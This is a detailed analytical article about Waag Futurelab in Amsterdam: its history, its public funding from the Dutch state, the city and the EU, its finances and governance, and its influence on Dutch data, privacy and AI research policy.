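# Waag Futurelab: funding, governance and influence on Dutch and EU technology policy

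## Waag's origins and the Dutch system that funds it, 1994 to 2020

Waag Futurelab is a foundation in Amsterdam that combines art, design and technology research with public events and teaching. It has about 60 staff and works from the Waag, a nearly six-hundred-year-old building on the Nieuwmarkt square. Waag's *Beleidsplan 2025* (2024), the policy plan for 2025 to 2028, divides the work among three departments. Waag Research does research and development, often with artists and residents; Waag Events organises exhibitions, workshops and conferences; Waag Academy runs courses for schools and professionals. Most of the foundation's funding is public money from the Dutch state, the city of Amsterdam and European research programmes. Waag also campaigns on how governments and large technology companies use data and software, so it criticises and advises some of the bodies that fund it.

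### From the Digital City to a media lab

Waag grew out of an experiment in public internet access. On 15 January 1994 the Amsterdam alderman Frank de Grave opened De Digitale Stad (the Digital City), an online community that people could join without a subscription. Its organisers had studied North American bulletin boards such as The Well and wanted a place where citizens, politicians and officials could debate in an election year. According to *De Digitale Stad*, a history of the project, the city helped pay for it. Marleen Stikker, who organised art and technology events at the cultural centre De Balie, became the Digital City's virtual mayor.

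Around the corner, at the music venue Paradiso, Caroline Nevejan was programming events for hackers, including the Galactic Hacker Party. In the first half of 1994, she and Stikker decided to set up a media lab together. In Waag's *What was it like?*, Stikker recalls that an open call for a new use of the Waag building hurried them along. They wrote the plan in October, established the foundation on 1 December 1994, won the tenancy in June 1995 and opened on 21 June 1996. They named it the Society for Old and New Media. The old media were gatherings of people in a room, which Stikker did not want to give up for cyberspace.

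The founders modelled Waag partly on the media lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but they wanted theirs to be open to the public. Paradiso, De Balie and the Dutch bank Rabobank gave financial support in the early years, according to *Don't take the world as it is*, a history that the foundation published for its fifteenth anniversary in 2009. Waag's first well-known product, a café reading table with newspapers, magazines and internet access, won the Rotterdam Design Prize in 1997. Stikker and her colleagues then formed a company with an investor to sell more of the tables, but it failed.

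Later projects took place out in the city. For Amsterdam RealTime, in 2002, residents carried GPS devices for a week while a screen at the municipal archives showed a map drawn from their movements. Some changed their routes once they knew others could see the map.

### Fairphone, PublicSpaces and the Public Stack

*Technology is not neutral*, Waag's current description of itself, takes its title from the conviction behind this work. Whoever designs a device decides who can repair it, who sees the data and who earns from it, and another designer could have chosen differently. Stikker made the same point about new media in 2009: "It's not an act of God; it's human activity." If that is right, criticism alone is a poor response. The hackers and makers whose approach Waag follows would open the device, identify the design choices and try to build a version with different ones. Waag has long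 used their slogan, "If you can't open it, you don't own it." In 2004 it co-founded the Dutch branch of Creative Commons, which promotes licences for sharing creative work, and in 2007 it opened a Fablab, a workshop where members of the public can use digital fabrication machines.

Fairphone came out of this research into open design, in which makers share their drawings and instructions. According to Waag, people in the programme unscrewed a smartphone and asked whether someone could design one more fairly and sustainably. Waag now dates this to ten years before 2024. That must be too late, because Waag Society's *Beleidsplan 2013*, which covers 2013 to 2016, already mentions a fair-trade prize for the project. Under that plan, ideas with commercial prospects went to a separate company, Waag Products BV, which carried the business risk and whose proceeds were to support the foundation. The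 Onassis Foundation's short biography *Marleen Stikker* also credits Waag Products with launching Fairphone, though such biographies tend to rely on information from their subjects.

PublicSpaces applies the same reasoning to online services. A public broadcaster or museum that reaches its audience through a commercial platform exposes that audience to the platform's tracking, whatever its own principles. Waag joined the broadcasters VPRO and BNNVARA, the Eye Filmmuseum and other institutions in this coalition, which looks for alternatives to reduce dependence on large technology companies. The partners held their first conference, entirely online, in March 2021, according to Waag's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2021*. Waag has also switched to open-source software for file storage, video meetings and messaging, and keeps proprietary programs only for finance and personnel. It later added social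 media servers.

The Public Stack is Waag's design method based on that conviction. In engineering, a "stack" is the layers of hardware and software on which an application rests. Designers using the method make public values, such as privacy, openness and democratic control, explicit at each layer.

An app that tells a commuter which tram to catch can serve as an illustration, using the layers that software engineers commonly distinguish:

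| Layer | A choice that someone makes |
|---|---|
| Phone | Whether the owner can replace the battery or has to replace the handset |
| Operating system and app store | Who may publish the app, and who can remove it |
| Servers | Which company hosts them, and which country's courts can demand the records |
| Data | Whether the app forgets each trip or stores it under the traveller's name |
| Code | Whether outsiders can inspect it, and which other companies' services it contacts |
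| Screen | Whether location sharing starts switched on or off |
| Ownership and income | Whether advertisers, travellers or a transport authority pay, and so whom the app has to satisfy |

Examining each layer separately matters because a good choice in one does not carry over to the next. A city could publish all the source code for its tram planner and still pass travellers' positions to Google by using Google's map. However, the method does not settle conflicts between values, so someone still has to choose between them. For example, an app that deletes its record of every trip protects privacy but gives the transport authority less evidence about where to run more trams.

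Waag has worked on several of these layers in its own projects. In Hollandse Luchten, residents of the Rijnmond region measure their surroundings using sensors with an open design. They own the data and keep it on a shared platform. Urbanite, which is closer to the tram example, was meant to give citizens more say over the records that map services and delivery apps collect about their movements.

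### How the state and the city award culture grants

Waag generally charges no admission, so little of this brings in ticket income. Its base funding is a structural grant, which supports an institution's running costs and programme as a whole over several years.

At national level, that money comes mainly through the basic infrastructure (BIS), the set of cultural institutions and funds that the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (OCW) finances directly in four-year periods. The present system began in 2009. The ministry publishes a regulation listing the functions it wants institutions to fill and the conditions for each, and institutions then apply for a particular function. Since 2021 Waag has been funded as a future lab, which must present design and technology work of national or international importance and run programmes on current social questions.

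The application goes to the Council for Culture (Raad voor Cultuur), an independent body that advises the minister. The council checks whether the application meets the relevant article of the regulation, and confirmed that Waag's did for 2025 to 2028 (Raad voor Cultuur, 2024), but it mainly judges quality. For the 2017–2020 round, it considered past performance as well as plans, reasoning that an institution's record indicates how realistic its promises are. Its advisers read annual accounts, attended activities and interviewed the institution. The council then recommends a sum or a refusal. It can also answer "ja, mits" (yes, provided that), a favourable verdict with conditions.

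The minister decides and may depart from the council's advice. In the first BIS round, institutions applied in January 2008, the council advised in May and again in July, and the minister announced the outcome on 16 September, in Ministerie van OCW's *Cultuursubsidies 2009–2012* (2008). He granted just over €530 million for 2009 to 205 institutions and eight funds. According to the ministry's list of awards, Waag received the basic amount that the council had recommended in July, while V2_, a comparable media lab in Rotterdam, received €43,565 a year more than the July figure.

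Institutions reapply every four years. In principle any of them can lose its subsidy, but the distribution of money changes less than the list of recipients. In the 2005–2008 round, under the previous system, 77 institutions received a subsidy for the first time and 67 lost theirs, but these changes together involved only 2.5 percent of the budget.

Amsterdam runs its own four-year funding round parallel to the national one, and an institution can hold grants from both. Under the arrangement described in Gemeente Amsterdam (2015), the city selects and funds a limited number of institutions itself, known as the Amsterdam basic infrastructure (A-BIS), and the Amsterdam Fund for the Arts (AFK) awards the remaining grants. The city wanted to distance a large share of individual grant decisions from politics.

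The mayor and aldermen still adopt the AFK's rules, on a proposal from its board. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Regeling Vierjarige subsidies Kunstenplan 2025-2028* (2023), the board appoints a committee of experts to advise on each application. Theatre applicants asked for €10.9 million in that round and the experts recommended €8.8 million, according to the AFK's *Inleiding regeling Vierjarige subsidies 2025*. Waag belonged to the A-BIS from 2021 to 2024 and has held an AFK grant since 2025.

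### How a European research grant differs

A European research grant pays for one defined project and ends when the project does. The European Commission chooses a subject and publishes a call for proposals. Organisations from several countries usually form a consortium and submit a joint proposal that divides the tasks and budget among them. Outside experts score the proposals, and the Commission funds the best until the money for the call runs out. The experts judge a plan and the team's ability to carry it out, whereas the Council for Culture judges whether an institution deserves a place in the national system.

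Waag employs legal and financial specialists so that it can join and lead such consortia. In its plan for 2013 to 2016, it counted six European projects. By the next plan, Waag Society's *Beleidsplan 2017-2020*, it was a partner in STARTS, a Commission programme that brings artists together with scientists and engineers.

Waag's structural grant and project income depend on each other. Waag Society said in the earlier plan that it was not fully dependent on culture subsidies, because it earned a high share of its own income. It also called those subsidies invaluable, because they paid for artistic research and enabled it to take part in national and European programmes. A cut in the structural grant could therefore reduce Waag's project income as well.

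### Waag's grants before 2021

The state was funding Waag long before it created the future lab category, under a succession of other labels:

| Period | National funder | Category | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Ministry | Visual arts | €485,196 |
| 2005–2008 | Ministry | Visual arts | €710,250 |
| 2009–2012 | Ministry, through the BIS | Development institution | €766,764 (in 2009) |
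| 2013–2014 | Creative Industries Fund | Multi-year programme | up to €500,000 (advised) |

Waag's grant rose in 2005, but by less than it had hoped. It had asked for €940,000 a year, and the ministry followed the Council for Culture's advice to grant about three quarters of that.

Waag left the BIS in 2013. In a 2011 letter, the cabinet had told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it would cut €200 million from culture, about €125 million of it from the BIS. It wanted cultural institutions to earn more of their own income. In the same letter it argued for a smaller BIS and left innovation and small-scale initiatives to the culture funds. This is very probably why Waag moved to the Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie (Creative Industries Fund), because the other media labs moved with it. V2_, Mediamatic and Steim had all been development institutions in the BIS, and the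 fund approved programmes from all three, as well as Waag, for the next period.

That fund had only just become a broad culture fund for architecture, design and related fields, on 1 January 2013, according to the Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie's *Jaarverslag 2013*. Waag, which had an interest in the sector's standing, says it helped persuade the government to treat the creative industries as a key area for innovation, but this claim rests on Waag's own account.

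Of the 27 applicants on the list from the Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie, 18 were to receive nothing. Waag asked for €1.2 million over two years, and the advice was to grant it €1 million, the largest sum on the list. That was still about a third less per year than the ministry had paid in 2009.

Waag's clearest setback came from the city, apparently in 2008, when the Amsterdam arts council advised leaving Waag and Steim out of the municipal arts plan. In a furious reply, Waag Society accused the council of valuing only finished work on stages and museum walls and of ignoring the laboratory function of art, which the city's own policy endorsed. Stikker, who signed the reply, cited a street game in which players fought over the flag of Fort Amsterdam on a virtual map of old Manhattan, and said it was certainly art. She also pointed out that the Council for Culture had just judged Waag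 worthy of national support. This account of the arts council's position relies only on Waag's reply. It is unclear whether the city followed the advice, but in the plan for 2013 to 2016 Waag named the city among its culture funders.

Waag's national grants before 2001 and from 2015 to 2020 remain to be established, as do the city's amounts before 2021.

In June 2020 the Raad voor Cultuur (2020) gave Waag a "ja, mits" (a conditional yes) for the BIS and recommended €1 million a year. It rejected eight other design applicants, including Next Nature Network and the festival TodaysArt. Until then Het Nieuwe Instituut in Rotterdam had been the only design institution in the BIS. The Stimuleringsfonds Creatieve Industrie (2020) counted nine for the new period, which made about €5 million a year more available to the sector. The Amsterdamse Kunstraad (2020), which had once wanted Waag out of the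 city's plan, assessed it for the A-BIS that same year. Waag rejoined the BIS and entered the A-BIS in 2021.

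## Who pays for Waag and who controls it since 2021

Waag entered the BIS as a future lab on 1 January 2021 with debts that exceeded its assets by €874,628, according to its annual accounts, *Jaarrekening 2021* (2022). Most of this gap predated the pandemic, since Waag's *Financiële verantwoording 2018* (2019) shows a gap of €766,808 two years earlier. Waag's income in 2018 was €2.9 million, including €540,498 in structural funding from the Creative Industries Fund and €127,853 from the AFK.

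An organisation can keep going for years in that condition if its funders pay in advance. Waag bills instalments on some projects before it has done the work, and books the unearned part as a debt. At the end of 2022 these advances came to €1,278,404, almost as much as the €1,302,245 Waag had in the bank, according to its *Annual accounts Year 2023* (2024).

### The repair and the loss of 2024

The BIS grant greatly increased Waag's structural funding, which had totalled €420,000 in 2020. In 2021 OCW paid €1,078,507 and the city paid €203,400. EU project grants nearly doubled that year, from €1,143,074 to €2,073,577. Waag's income rose by 59 percent to €5.03 million, and it made a surplus of €424,179.

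Its equity (assets minus debts) was positive by the end of 2022 and reached €194,738 a year later. Part of that equity consists of expected tax relief. Waag may set its past losses against future taxable profits, and it counts the tax it expects to save as an asset. The relief is worth something only if the profits come. Subtracting it gives a weaker picture:

| End of year | Equity | Expected tax relief | Equity without the relief |
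|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −€293,324 | €157,125 | −€450,449 |
| 2022 | €51,433 | €139,320 | −€87,887 |
| 2023 | €194,738 | €108,435 | €86,303 |
| 2024 | €64,507 | €139,497 | −€74,990 |

By this stricter measure, Waag was out of the red at only one of these four year-ends.

Waag lost €161,293 in 2024, according to its *Jaarrekening 2024* (2025). In Waag's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), the supervisory board blamed the loss on below-budget turnover and described costs as under control. Income fell entirely because project grants dropped by €390,771, or 15 percent, while commissions and structural grants both grew. Costs also rose by €160,619, entirely because of overheads. The extra overheads were about as large as the loss, although Waag may have budgeted for them, in which case the board's description is fair.

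The board also considered Waag's equity to be in order, although at the end of 2024 it would have covered less than five days of spending. In its accounts for 2021 and 2023, Waag included a note on material uncertainty about its ability to continue operating, but added that the uncertainty was shrinking. It left the note out of the 2024 accounts, even though equity had just fallen by two thirds.

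Waag has since published its annual report for 2025, the first year of its current grants. It is not yet clear whether Waag recovered that year.

### How much of the money is European

EU grants made up 33 percent of Waag's income in 2018, 36 percent in 2020 and 41 percent in 2021. Waag's 2024 accounts no longer list EU grants separately, but include them in a total of €2,145,222 in project grants from all public bodies.

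For 2024 Waag says only that European programmes and partnerships formed over 30 percent of its project portfolio, "as usual", without specifying whether it counted projects or euros. It probably counted projects, because EU grants made up more than half of its combined project grants and direct earnings in 2021, and 30 percent of the money would therefore be an odd share to call usual. If so, about 20 of the 65 projects Waag worked on in 2024 were European. The European projects included Mobifree, which develops alternative software for mobile phones, and Enforce, which examines whether authorities can use residents' own environmental measurements to enforce rules.

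This money adds little to Waag's reserves. Waag books a grant as income in the year it incurs the costs the grant covers, so income and expenditure rise and fall together. When one project ends before another begins, Waag still has to pay salaries without the project income. Waag also passes some of the money on to artists and designers. It says that Dutch and European research programmes enabled it to spend more than €1 million on commissions, artworks and residencies for them in the years before 2024.

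### The budget for 2025 to 2028

For the current grant period Waag budgeted costs of €5.45 million a year at 2023 prices. More than three quarters of that goes on staff, the equivalent of about 55 full-time posts plus some temporary workers. The plan was more ambitious than Waag's recent income could support, and most of the growth was to come from the state and the city:

| Source of income | 2024, actual | 2025–2028, planned per year |
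|---|---|---|
| Structural grants | €1,486,412 (31%) | €2,063,743 (37%) |
| Project grants | €2,145,222 (45%) | about €2.2 million (40%) |
| Commissions, private funds and courses | €1,126,282 (24%) | about €1.3 million (23%) |

Of the last share, Waag expected 21 percent from commissions and private funds and 2 percent from courses.

Waag planned for structural funding of €1,592,203 from OCW and €471,540 from the AFK. The AFK granted the full amount, roughly twice what the city had paid in 2024. OCW granted €1,192,203, the amount the Council for Culture had recommended and the same as Waag's 2023 grant. Only the AFK application succeeded in full, although the supervisory board later wrote that both had.

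The council did not explain why it recommended €400,000 less than Waag had asked for. The limited budget is probably a better explanation than doubts about quality. OCW had set aside €1,779,900 a year for two future labs, and three institutions applied. Granting Waag's full request would have left €187,697 for the other lab.

If both requests had been granted in full, structural grants would have covered 38 percent of the €5.45 million in costs. (Waag gives 37 percent, probably because it calculated the share from planned income, which exceeded costs.) With the €400,000 shortfall, they cover €1,663,743, or 31 percent. That is about the same share as in 2024, so the increase in the city grant has kept structural funding in line with the organisation's growth.

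Waag must either raise the €400,000 from projects and commissions, its most variable income, to keep to the same budget, or scale back the plan. At the average staff cost implied by the budget, the sum would pay for about five full-time posts. Waag had wanted to appoint three design researchers, to do work led by curiosity rather than by a client's question, and an "impact officer" to deal with the many parties and rules involved in large social transitions. Project funders are less likely to pay for posts like these, because the work does not belong to any one project.

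### What the Council for Culture thought of Waag

The Raad voor Cultuur's assessment, *Stichting Waag Society*, is mostly favourable. The council considered Waag strong at formulating visions of the future and said Waag had firmly established itself as an expert between 2021 and 2024. It praised Waag for supplying the national media with essays and opinions, criticising big technology companies and working on alternatives to their products. It also valued the annual PublicSpaces conference and trusted Waag to extend its influence on public debate.

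The council's main criticism was that the plan lacked a vision for how Waag would present its research, although a future lab has to present design and technology to the public. The council wanted Waag to become more visible and recognisable, and thought that having its own space would help.

Waag has been trying since 2019 to get the ground floor of the Waag building for exhibitions and events. In September of that year it gave notice to the restaurant that sublets the space. The dispute went to court, where the judge told Waag to examine whether it could work with the restaurant, but the two sides did not reach an agreement. Waag still prepared to programme the ground floor from 2025, and it was counting on events and courses to broaden its income. In March 2025 the space was still not available, and the supervisory board hoped that it would be at some point.

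The council also criticised the lack of diversity in Waag's audience. Waag had held presentations in Amsterdam Nieuw-West, Noord and Zuidoost, but few people from diverse backgrounds came. The council welcomed Waag's new plan to work more with vocational colleges, but warned that holding events in a neighbourhood or working with vocational students does not automatically produce a diverse audience. Waag's central idea is that knowledge should come from society as well as from academics and creative professionals, and the council concluded that Waag was falling short of it. Waag acknowledged that it was recruiting too few staff from diverse backgrounds, even after hiring specialist agencies.

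The council judged Waag's finances reasonably healthy, based on the 2022 accounts, but found little support in the application for the expected growth in earned income. It also objected that the budget did not balance, because income exceeded costs every year. That objection is hard to reconcile with its advice that Waag add to its low equity, since a foundation builds equity mainly by taking in more than it spends. Waag's own income grew by 20 percent in 2024, which partly answered the doubt about earned income but was not enough to prevent a loss.

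The AFK's advisers saw "a clear artistic signature", according to the supervisory board. They liked that Waag treats digital culture as part of wider social problems instead of as a separate subject.

### The founder, the directors and the supervisory board

As a foundation, Waag has no shareholders or members, so nobody can buy a controlling stake or vote out its management at a general meeting. Formal control lies with its director, co-founder Marleen Stikker, and the supervisory board she answers to.

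The board has five members, listed in Waag's *ANBI information*, the disclosures that Dutch public-benefit organisations make for tax purposes:

- Hans Rob de Reus, chair
- Hans van Leeuwen, treasurer
- Haydee Sheombar
- Uri Rosenthal
- Nikki Gonnissen

Board members receive no pay. Under the rules Waag described in 2024, they serve four years and can stay for one more term. The board meets the director and the management team every quarter, holds a performance review with the director and evaluates itself once a year. The finance director can contact the treasurer directly, so the board does not have to rely on the director for financial news, which matters because Waag's reserve is so small.

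The term limit leads to turnover. Liesbet van Zoonen stepped down as chair when she reached it, and the treasurer, De Reus, succeeded her. Pauline Westendorp left in 2024 at the end of her second term. Stikker, the founder-director, has been at Waag for more than three decades, while a supervisor can serve eight years at most. That gives her a considerable advantage in knowledge and contacts over the people who supervise her.

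Waag has reduced its dependence on Stikker in other ways. She delegated daily management to a team that meets weekly and covers research, finance, legal affairs, operations, communications and organisational culture. She handed over more during a sabbatical, which left her freer to act as strategist and public face. The team also meets the heads of programme monthly, and they share their minutes with the staff. The works council, which represents employees, formally meets management four times a year and the supervisory board once. In 2024, for the first time, colleagues other than Stikker accounted for most of Waag's media publications. By then, about half the staff had trained in public speaking.

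Two appointments in 2026 continued this shift. Sander van der Waal, research director since 2022, became strategy director. His task is to turn research into lasting change, for example through new policies, contributions to public debate or parts of a public digital infrastructure. Judith Veenkamp, who joined in 2017 and had led the Smart Citizens Lab, became research director and now leads all the research. Both already worked at Waag, so the appointments spread responsibility but did not bring in an outsider's view.

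Directors' pay is well below the legal maximum for publicly funded bodies. Stikker received €145,416 in 2024, including pension contributions, against a ceiling of €233,000. Since 2023 Waag has based its salaries on the collective agreement for universities.

In May 2025 Waag registered as a Zoöp, an organisational form that commits it to considering the interests of other living things as well as people. The director and the supervisory board still hold formal authority.

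### How independent Waag is of its funders

Waag criticises governments but gets about three quarters of its income from public grants. It might soften its criticism to protect that funding.

The state funds future labs for activities that include research, experiment, debate and reflection, and its conditions do not prescribe Waag's opinions. Waag reports on its work each year, and it stated that in 2024 it had carried out its plan in line with the grant decisions of OCW and the city. The council can add its own expectations, as it did when it asked Waag to explain its diversity policy more fully in its next annual report.

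The council, which advises the state, recommended state funding for Waag partly because Waag tries to influence government policy. It said that Waag's social significance lay partly in influencing policy and shaping opinion through publications, public debate and conversations with policymakers.

There is some evidence that Waag has not lost its grants for criticising government. In its plan for 2025 to 2028, Waag wrote that the interests and structures of "Big Tech, Big Capital and Big Government" should be exposed. The council gave the plan a positive recommendation. In 2024 Waag also worked on a study which found that people had too little control over the data government holds about them, and that public agencies protected those data poorly when sharing them. According to Waag, the Dutch data protection authority confirmed that outsiders could harvest personal data from government sources.

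This evidence is limited, however, because digital privacy is mainly the responsibility of other ministries, and OCW can easily tolerate criticism of them. Sustained criticism of OCW's own policy would be a stronger test. Waag did complain in its plan that the BIS reserved too little money for future labs, but any applicant might say that. Self-censorship would also be hard to detect, since annual reports don't show which articles Waag decided not to write.

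Waag's main protections are the distance between politicians and the experts who assess it, and the four-year term of its grants. A minister annoyed by an opinion piece would normally have to wait for the next grant round and then explain any departure from the council's advice. But renewal gives the funder considerable power. The OCW grant covers 22 percent of budgeted costs, equivalent to about sixteen full-time posts, and Waag's equity at the end of 2024 could have replaced the grant for less than three weeks.

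Waag has also advised the ministry, its main funder, on spending in a field where Waag itself works, which makes it an interested party. When Waag applied for its current grant in January 2024, it was developing a national programme for art and science with two OCW directorates. A conference in June led to policy advice to the ministry and, according to Waag, to a scheme through which the Creative Industries Fund and SIA, a funder of applied research, finance cooperation between universities of applied sciences and art institutions. The advice may well have been good, and the Council for Culture, rather than those directorates, assessed the grant application.

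Commissions can restrict an organisation more than structural grants do, because the client chooses the question and can give the next commission to someone else. Waag's clients include public bodies such as Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for roads and waterways. Waag does not break down the €1.1 million it earned in 2024 by client in its accounts, so the share that came from companies is unclear. It recorded no sponsorship or gifts from companies in 2023 or 2024, so technology firms had no influence over it through donations. Private funds contributed €231 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. The supervisory board wants to start a donor scheme, provisionally called Friends of the Waag.

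Both structural grants run out at the end of 2028, and the national funding system may change after that. Even with a good assessment, Waag could lose funding if the future lab category disappeared or had a smaller budget. In 2013, Waag and the other media labs left the BIS, and Waag ended up with a smaller grant from a culture fund. This time the city's grant expires too, so Waag has to renew nearly a third of its budget at once.

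## Advice and lobbying on data, AI and public values since 2020

Waag usually approaches Dutch and European lawmakers on digital policy as part of a coalition. Its regular partners include the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International and Open State Foundation, which campaigns for open government. In 2024 its staff also spoke at several round tables in the Tweede Kamer, where members of parliament question outside experts.

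Waag says that the data protection authority, the interior ministry, the association of municipalities and the central bank have consulted its experts on subjects such as algorithms, AI and digital identity. Waag sits on the advisory board of PONT, a design programme for the public sector, and has researched energy cooperatives on commission for a government consultative body on the physical environment. It also leads Smart Liveable Cities, one of 25 networks that propose subjects for the Dutch Research Council to fund.

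Waag counted about 180 media items that featured it in 2024, and the Council for Culture has praised its role in shaping opinion. Waag says that its debates and opinion pieces influence legislation in the Tweede Kamer and the European Parliament, but it does not name a specific law that they influenced.

### The coronavirus app

In 2020 the Dutch government planned an app to warn people who had been near someone with the coronavirus. Waag joined Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International, Privacy First and the civic technology group Code for NL in a coalition called Veilig tegen corona (Safe against corona). The coalition doubted that measuring proximity was the answer, but it drew up design principles that any such app would have to meet, before the app's design was settled.

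This was risky, because critics who write the conditions for a product can make it look more respectable than they think it is. But if the government was going to build the app anyway, staying out would have left the privacy safeguards to others.

Waag says that the health ministry adopted the principles in full, and that the app did not violate anyone's privacy because the coalition had been involved. The second claim gives the coalition too much credit. Much of the protection came from Apple and Google, two of the large technology companies that Waag criticises. The Dutch app ran on a system they had built into their phones. This system kept the record of encounters on each phone, so apps that used it could not compile a central register of who had met whom. The ministry could have chosen a different design, as France did, and the coalition may have helped to dissuade it.

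### The Digital Six and the digital agenda

Waag addresses politicians jointly with Bits of Freedom, Amnesty International, Open State Foundation, PublicSpaces and the Utrecht organisation SETUP, under the name Digital Six. Waag says that the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary at the interior ministry, the minister for legal protection and the data protection authority often consult the alliance. The alliance proposed an accord for the 2023 parliamentary election, but it is not yet clear how the parties responded.

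Waag's largest claim in this field is that it worked closely on the digital agenda of the state secretary for digital affairs, and that public values now feature prominently there after years of advocacy. The state secretary, Alexandra van Huffelen, opened the PublicSpaces conference in June 2024, so Waag clearly had access to her. It is harder to tell whether Waag changed her mind, since she may have come because she already agreed. A ministry can also adopt a phrase as broad as "public values" without changing which software it buys. A budget or purchasing rule that followed a specific request from Waag would be better evidence of influence.

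### Rules for sharing data

In 2024 Waag and the coalition Over Informatie Gesproken (Speaking of Information) proposed a stricter General Information Act that would require public bodies to accept and use data they had not created themselves.

In the IJmond, the area around the Tata Steel works, a local action group films the site, and Waag and the University of Amsterdam worked with residents on an AI tool that picks out suspicious clouds in the footage. Under Waag's proposal, an authority could not reject such material merely because residents had collected it. The authority would still need a standard for judging quality, because cheap sensors drift and people who collect evidence against a factory usually want a particular result. Waag reports making the proposal, but does not report that the cabinet or parliament adopted it.

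Waag and Commons Network, an organisation that promotes shared ownership and management, wrote the EU Code of Conduct for Data Sharing in the Social Economy. The social economy consists of cooperatives, associations, foundations and similar organisations that put a social aim before profit. Waag and Commons Network launched the code in Brussels in November 2024. According to Waag, the European Commission offers it on its website and European digitalisation hubs distribute it.

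If Waag wrote the code of conduct, it clearly influenced the wording. Its influence on behaviour is less certain, because the code applies only to organisations that choose to follow it, and Waag gives no figure for how many do.

In the Data Commons Collective, Waag works on health, transport and farming data with the city of Amsterdam, universities and two large companies, the supermarket group Ahold and the consultancy Deloitte. A data commons is a pool of data that its contributors manage together, so it is useful only if the companies that hold much of the data take part.

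### A public research agenda for AI

Outside evidence for Waag's influence is strongest in a less visible field, the choice of subjects for publicly funded research. The organisers of a national research agenda, the Nationale Wetenschapsagenda (NWA), condensed 11,700 questions from the Dutch public into 140. Researchers and social organisations formed 25 networks, known as routes, around these questions. The routes propose themes, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) invites consortia to apply for money to study them, according to NWO's *NWA ORC 2024* (2024). One route covers big data and, since 2023, AI. Tibor Bosse of Radboud University and Freek Bomhof of the research organisation TNO manage it, and Waag has assisted them since 2022.

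The public had sent in its questions in 2015, when big data was the main concern. Waag (2023) argued that AI had since changed so much that the public should be asked again. That spring it held panels with 32 citizens. After an introductory talk, participants chose examples of AI and said whether they wanted more research on them. Waag derived twelve themes from these conversations, and another 64 people commented on and ranked them online.

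Most of this took place within Waag's own network, so the 96 participants did not represent the country. Van der Burg and van den Ende acknowledge this in *Een maatschappelijke onderzoeksagenda voor AI* (2024) and describe the larger survey that followed. Waag ran that survey with the polling firm Ipsos I&O and the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, public bodies and research institutions.

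Ipsos I&O invited about 3,000 members of an invitation-only panel, and 1,327 took part between 4 and 10 March 2024. The firm weighted the answers by education, age, sex, region and ethnicity. Respondents first described in their own words what they associated with AI, what interested them and what worried them. They then rated ten examples of AI, drawn at random from a list of twenty, partly so they would know what the subject was. Finally, they chose the three themes they considered most important for research.

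The theme "fake news, fake photos and polarisation" came first with 58 percent, followed by power relations and concentrations of power with 37 percent and surveillance and freedom with 33 percent. If everyone chose three out of twelve themes, the average theme would get 25 percent, so fake news stands out much more than surveillance. Fake news also came first in every subgroup.

The written answers help to explain why. People feared they could no longer tell real from fake and felt they were losing their grip on the world. They hardly mentioned polarisation, so that part of the theme probably added little to its score. Many also saw benefits, especially in medicine, but only 34 of the 1,081 people who answered the question about worries said they had none.

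Respondents to the survey had to choose from twelve themes that came out of Waag's earlier, unrepresentative consultation. A subject that Waag's circle had overlooked could therefore appear in the written answers but not in the ranking, and weighting cannot correct this weakness.

Van der Burg and van den Ende recommended action against fake news and fake images, rules drafted together with the public, and an organisation that checks AI and takes complaints. They also wanted research projects in which society is the client, and calls for proposals that social organisations can join. Waag is such an organisation, so it stood to gain from that advice.

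### From the survey to the research council

Waag wrote in its annual report for 2024 that the survey had prompted an NWO call for AI that counters fake news and fake images. This cannot be NWO's 2024 call, which had transparency as its AI theme and required researchers to register by 9 April 2024, three weeks before Waag published the survey.

The 2024 call confirms that Waag's earlier consultation had an effect. Under the theme "Empowerment of Dutch citizens through Transparent AI", worth up to €6.75 million, NWO stated that citizens were increasingly worried about unequal power over AI, and cited Waag's report of August 2023. This confirmation comes from outside Waag, although the theme came from the route that Waag was assisting.

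The cited evidence, a single consultation of 96 people, mostly from Waag's network, also cannot show what Dutch citizens think, let alone that their worries are growing. The 2024 survey provided stronger evidence of the concern about power, but NWO had already chosen the theme.

Disinformation became a theme in the 2026 round. IXA's *Interdisciplinary consortia for complex challenges*, a notice for university researchers, lists "Fact and Fiction in the era of Generative AI" among twelve themes with €7.25 million each. The University of Groningen's *New NWA ORC call* uses the same title and lists workshops for applicants in February and March 2026. Neither notice credits Waag, but Waag says in *Support NWA Route* that it defined the call with the route's managers, based on the survey.

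Waag was commissioned to work out the theme of *Feit en Fictie in tijden van Generatieve AI* (Van den Ende and van der Burg, 2025), and did so through interviews with eight experts and a session with twelve participants. During this work, the emphasis moved away from AI that fights fake news. Van den Ende and van der Burg proposed that research should strengthen "epistemic agency", people's ability to judge whether digital content is true and how far to trust it.

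The change followed from the experts' view that detection software was unreliable and biased, and would continue to lag behind because most of the money goes into generating content. Knowing that a picture is AI-generated also does not show whether it misleads, since AI-generated content can be accurate. Van den Ende and van der Burg still thought the public could hardly protect itself without detection. They recommended combining it with education about AI and tools that show where content comes from, and wanted the research to concentrate on young people.

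Waag probably had even more influence on another theme in the 2024 call, although it publicizes this less. The Smart Liveable Cities route, which Waag leads, proposed research on new partnerships between government and residents, also worth up to €6.75 million. In its description of the theme, NWO observes that governments have many ways to work with companies but very few to work with residents' initiatives. Waag made the same point in its plan for 2025 to 2028 and had already produced a handbook on such "public-civil" cooperation.

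In both the AI route and the cities route, Waag helped to write the proposals that NWO then published, which is a more dependable form of influence than a round table. This also raises the question of a conflict of interest, because both themes required consortia to include civil society, the part of society for which Waag claims to speak.

### Civil servants and newsrooms

Municipalities often buy AI systems without the decision reaching a parliament or a research council, and their officials then have to work with them. In Waag's *Wanted*, Tilburg University and Waag invited municipal officials to two workshops on how to recognise problematic technology policy from the inside and what they could do about it. The project, Algo-Resist, was part of a larger study by the researcher Gijs van Maanen of how public bodies and companies interact over technology.

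Waag reports that participants often regarded criticism as a normal part of their job, but were more likely to see changing something as resistance. How much criticism they could express depended on their role, colleagues, working relationships and character. If this holds more widely, teaching officials to spot a flawed algorithm will achieve little unless they also have the authority to stop it. But it may not, since officials who respond to an invitation about resisting technology are probably more critical than their colleagues.

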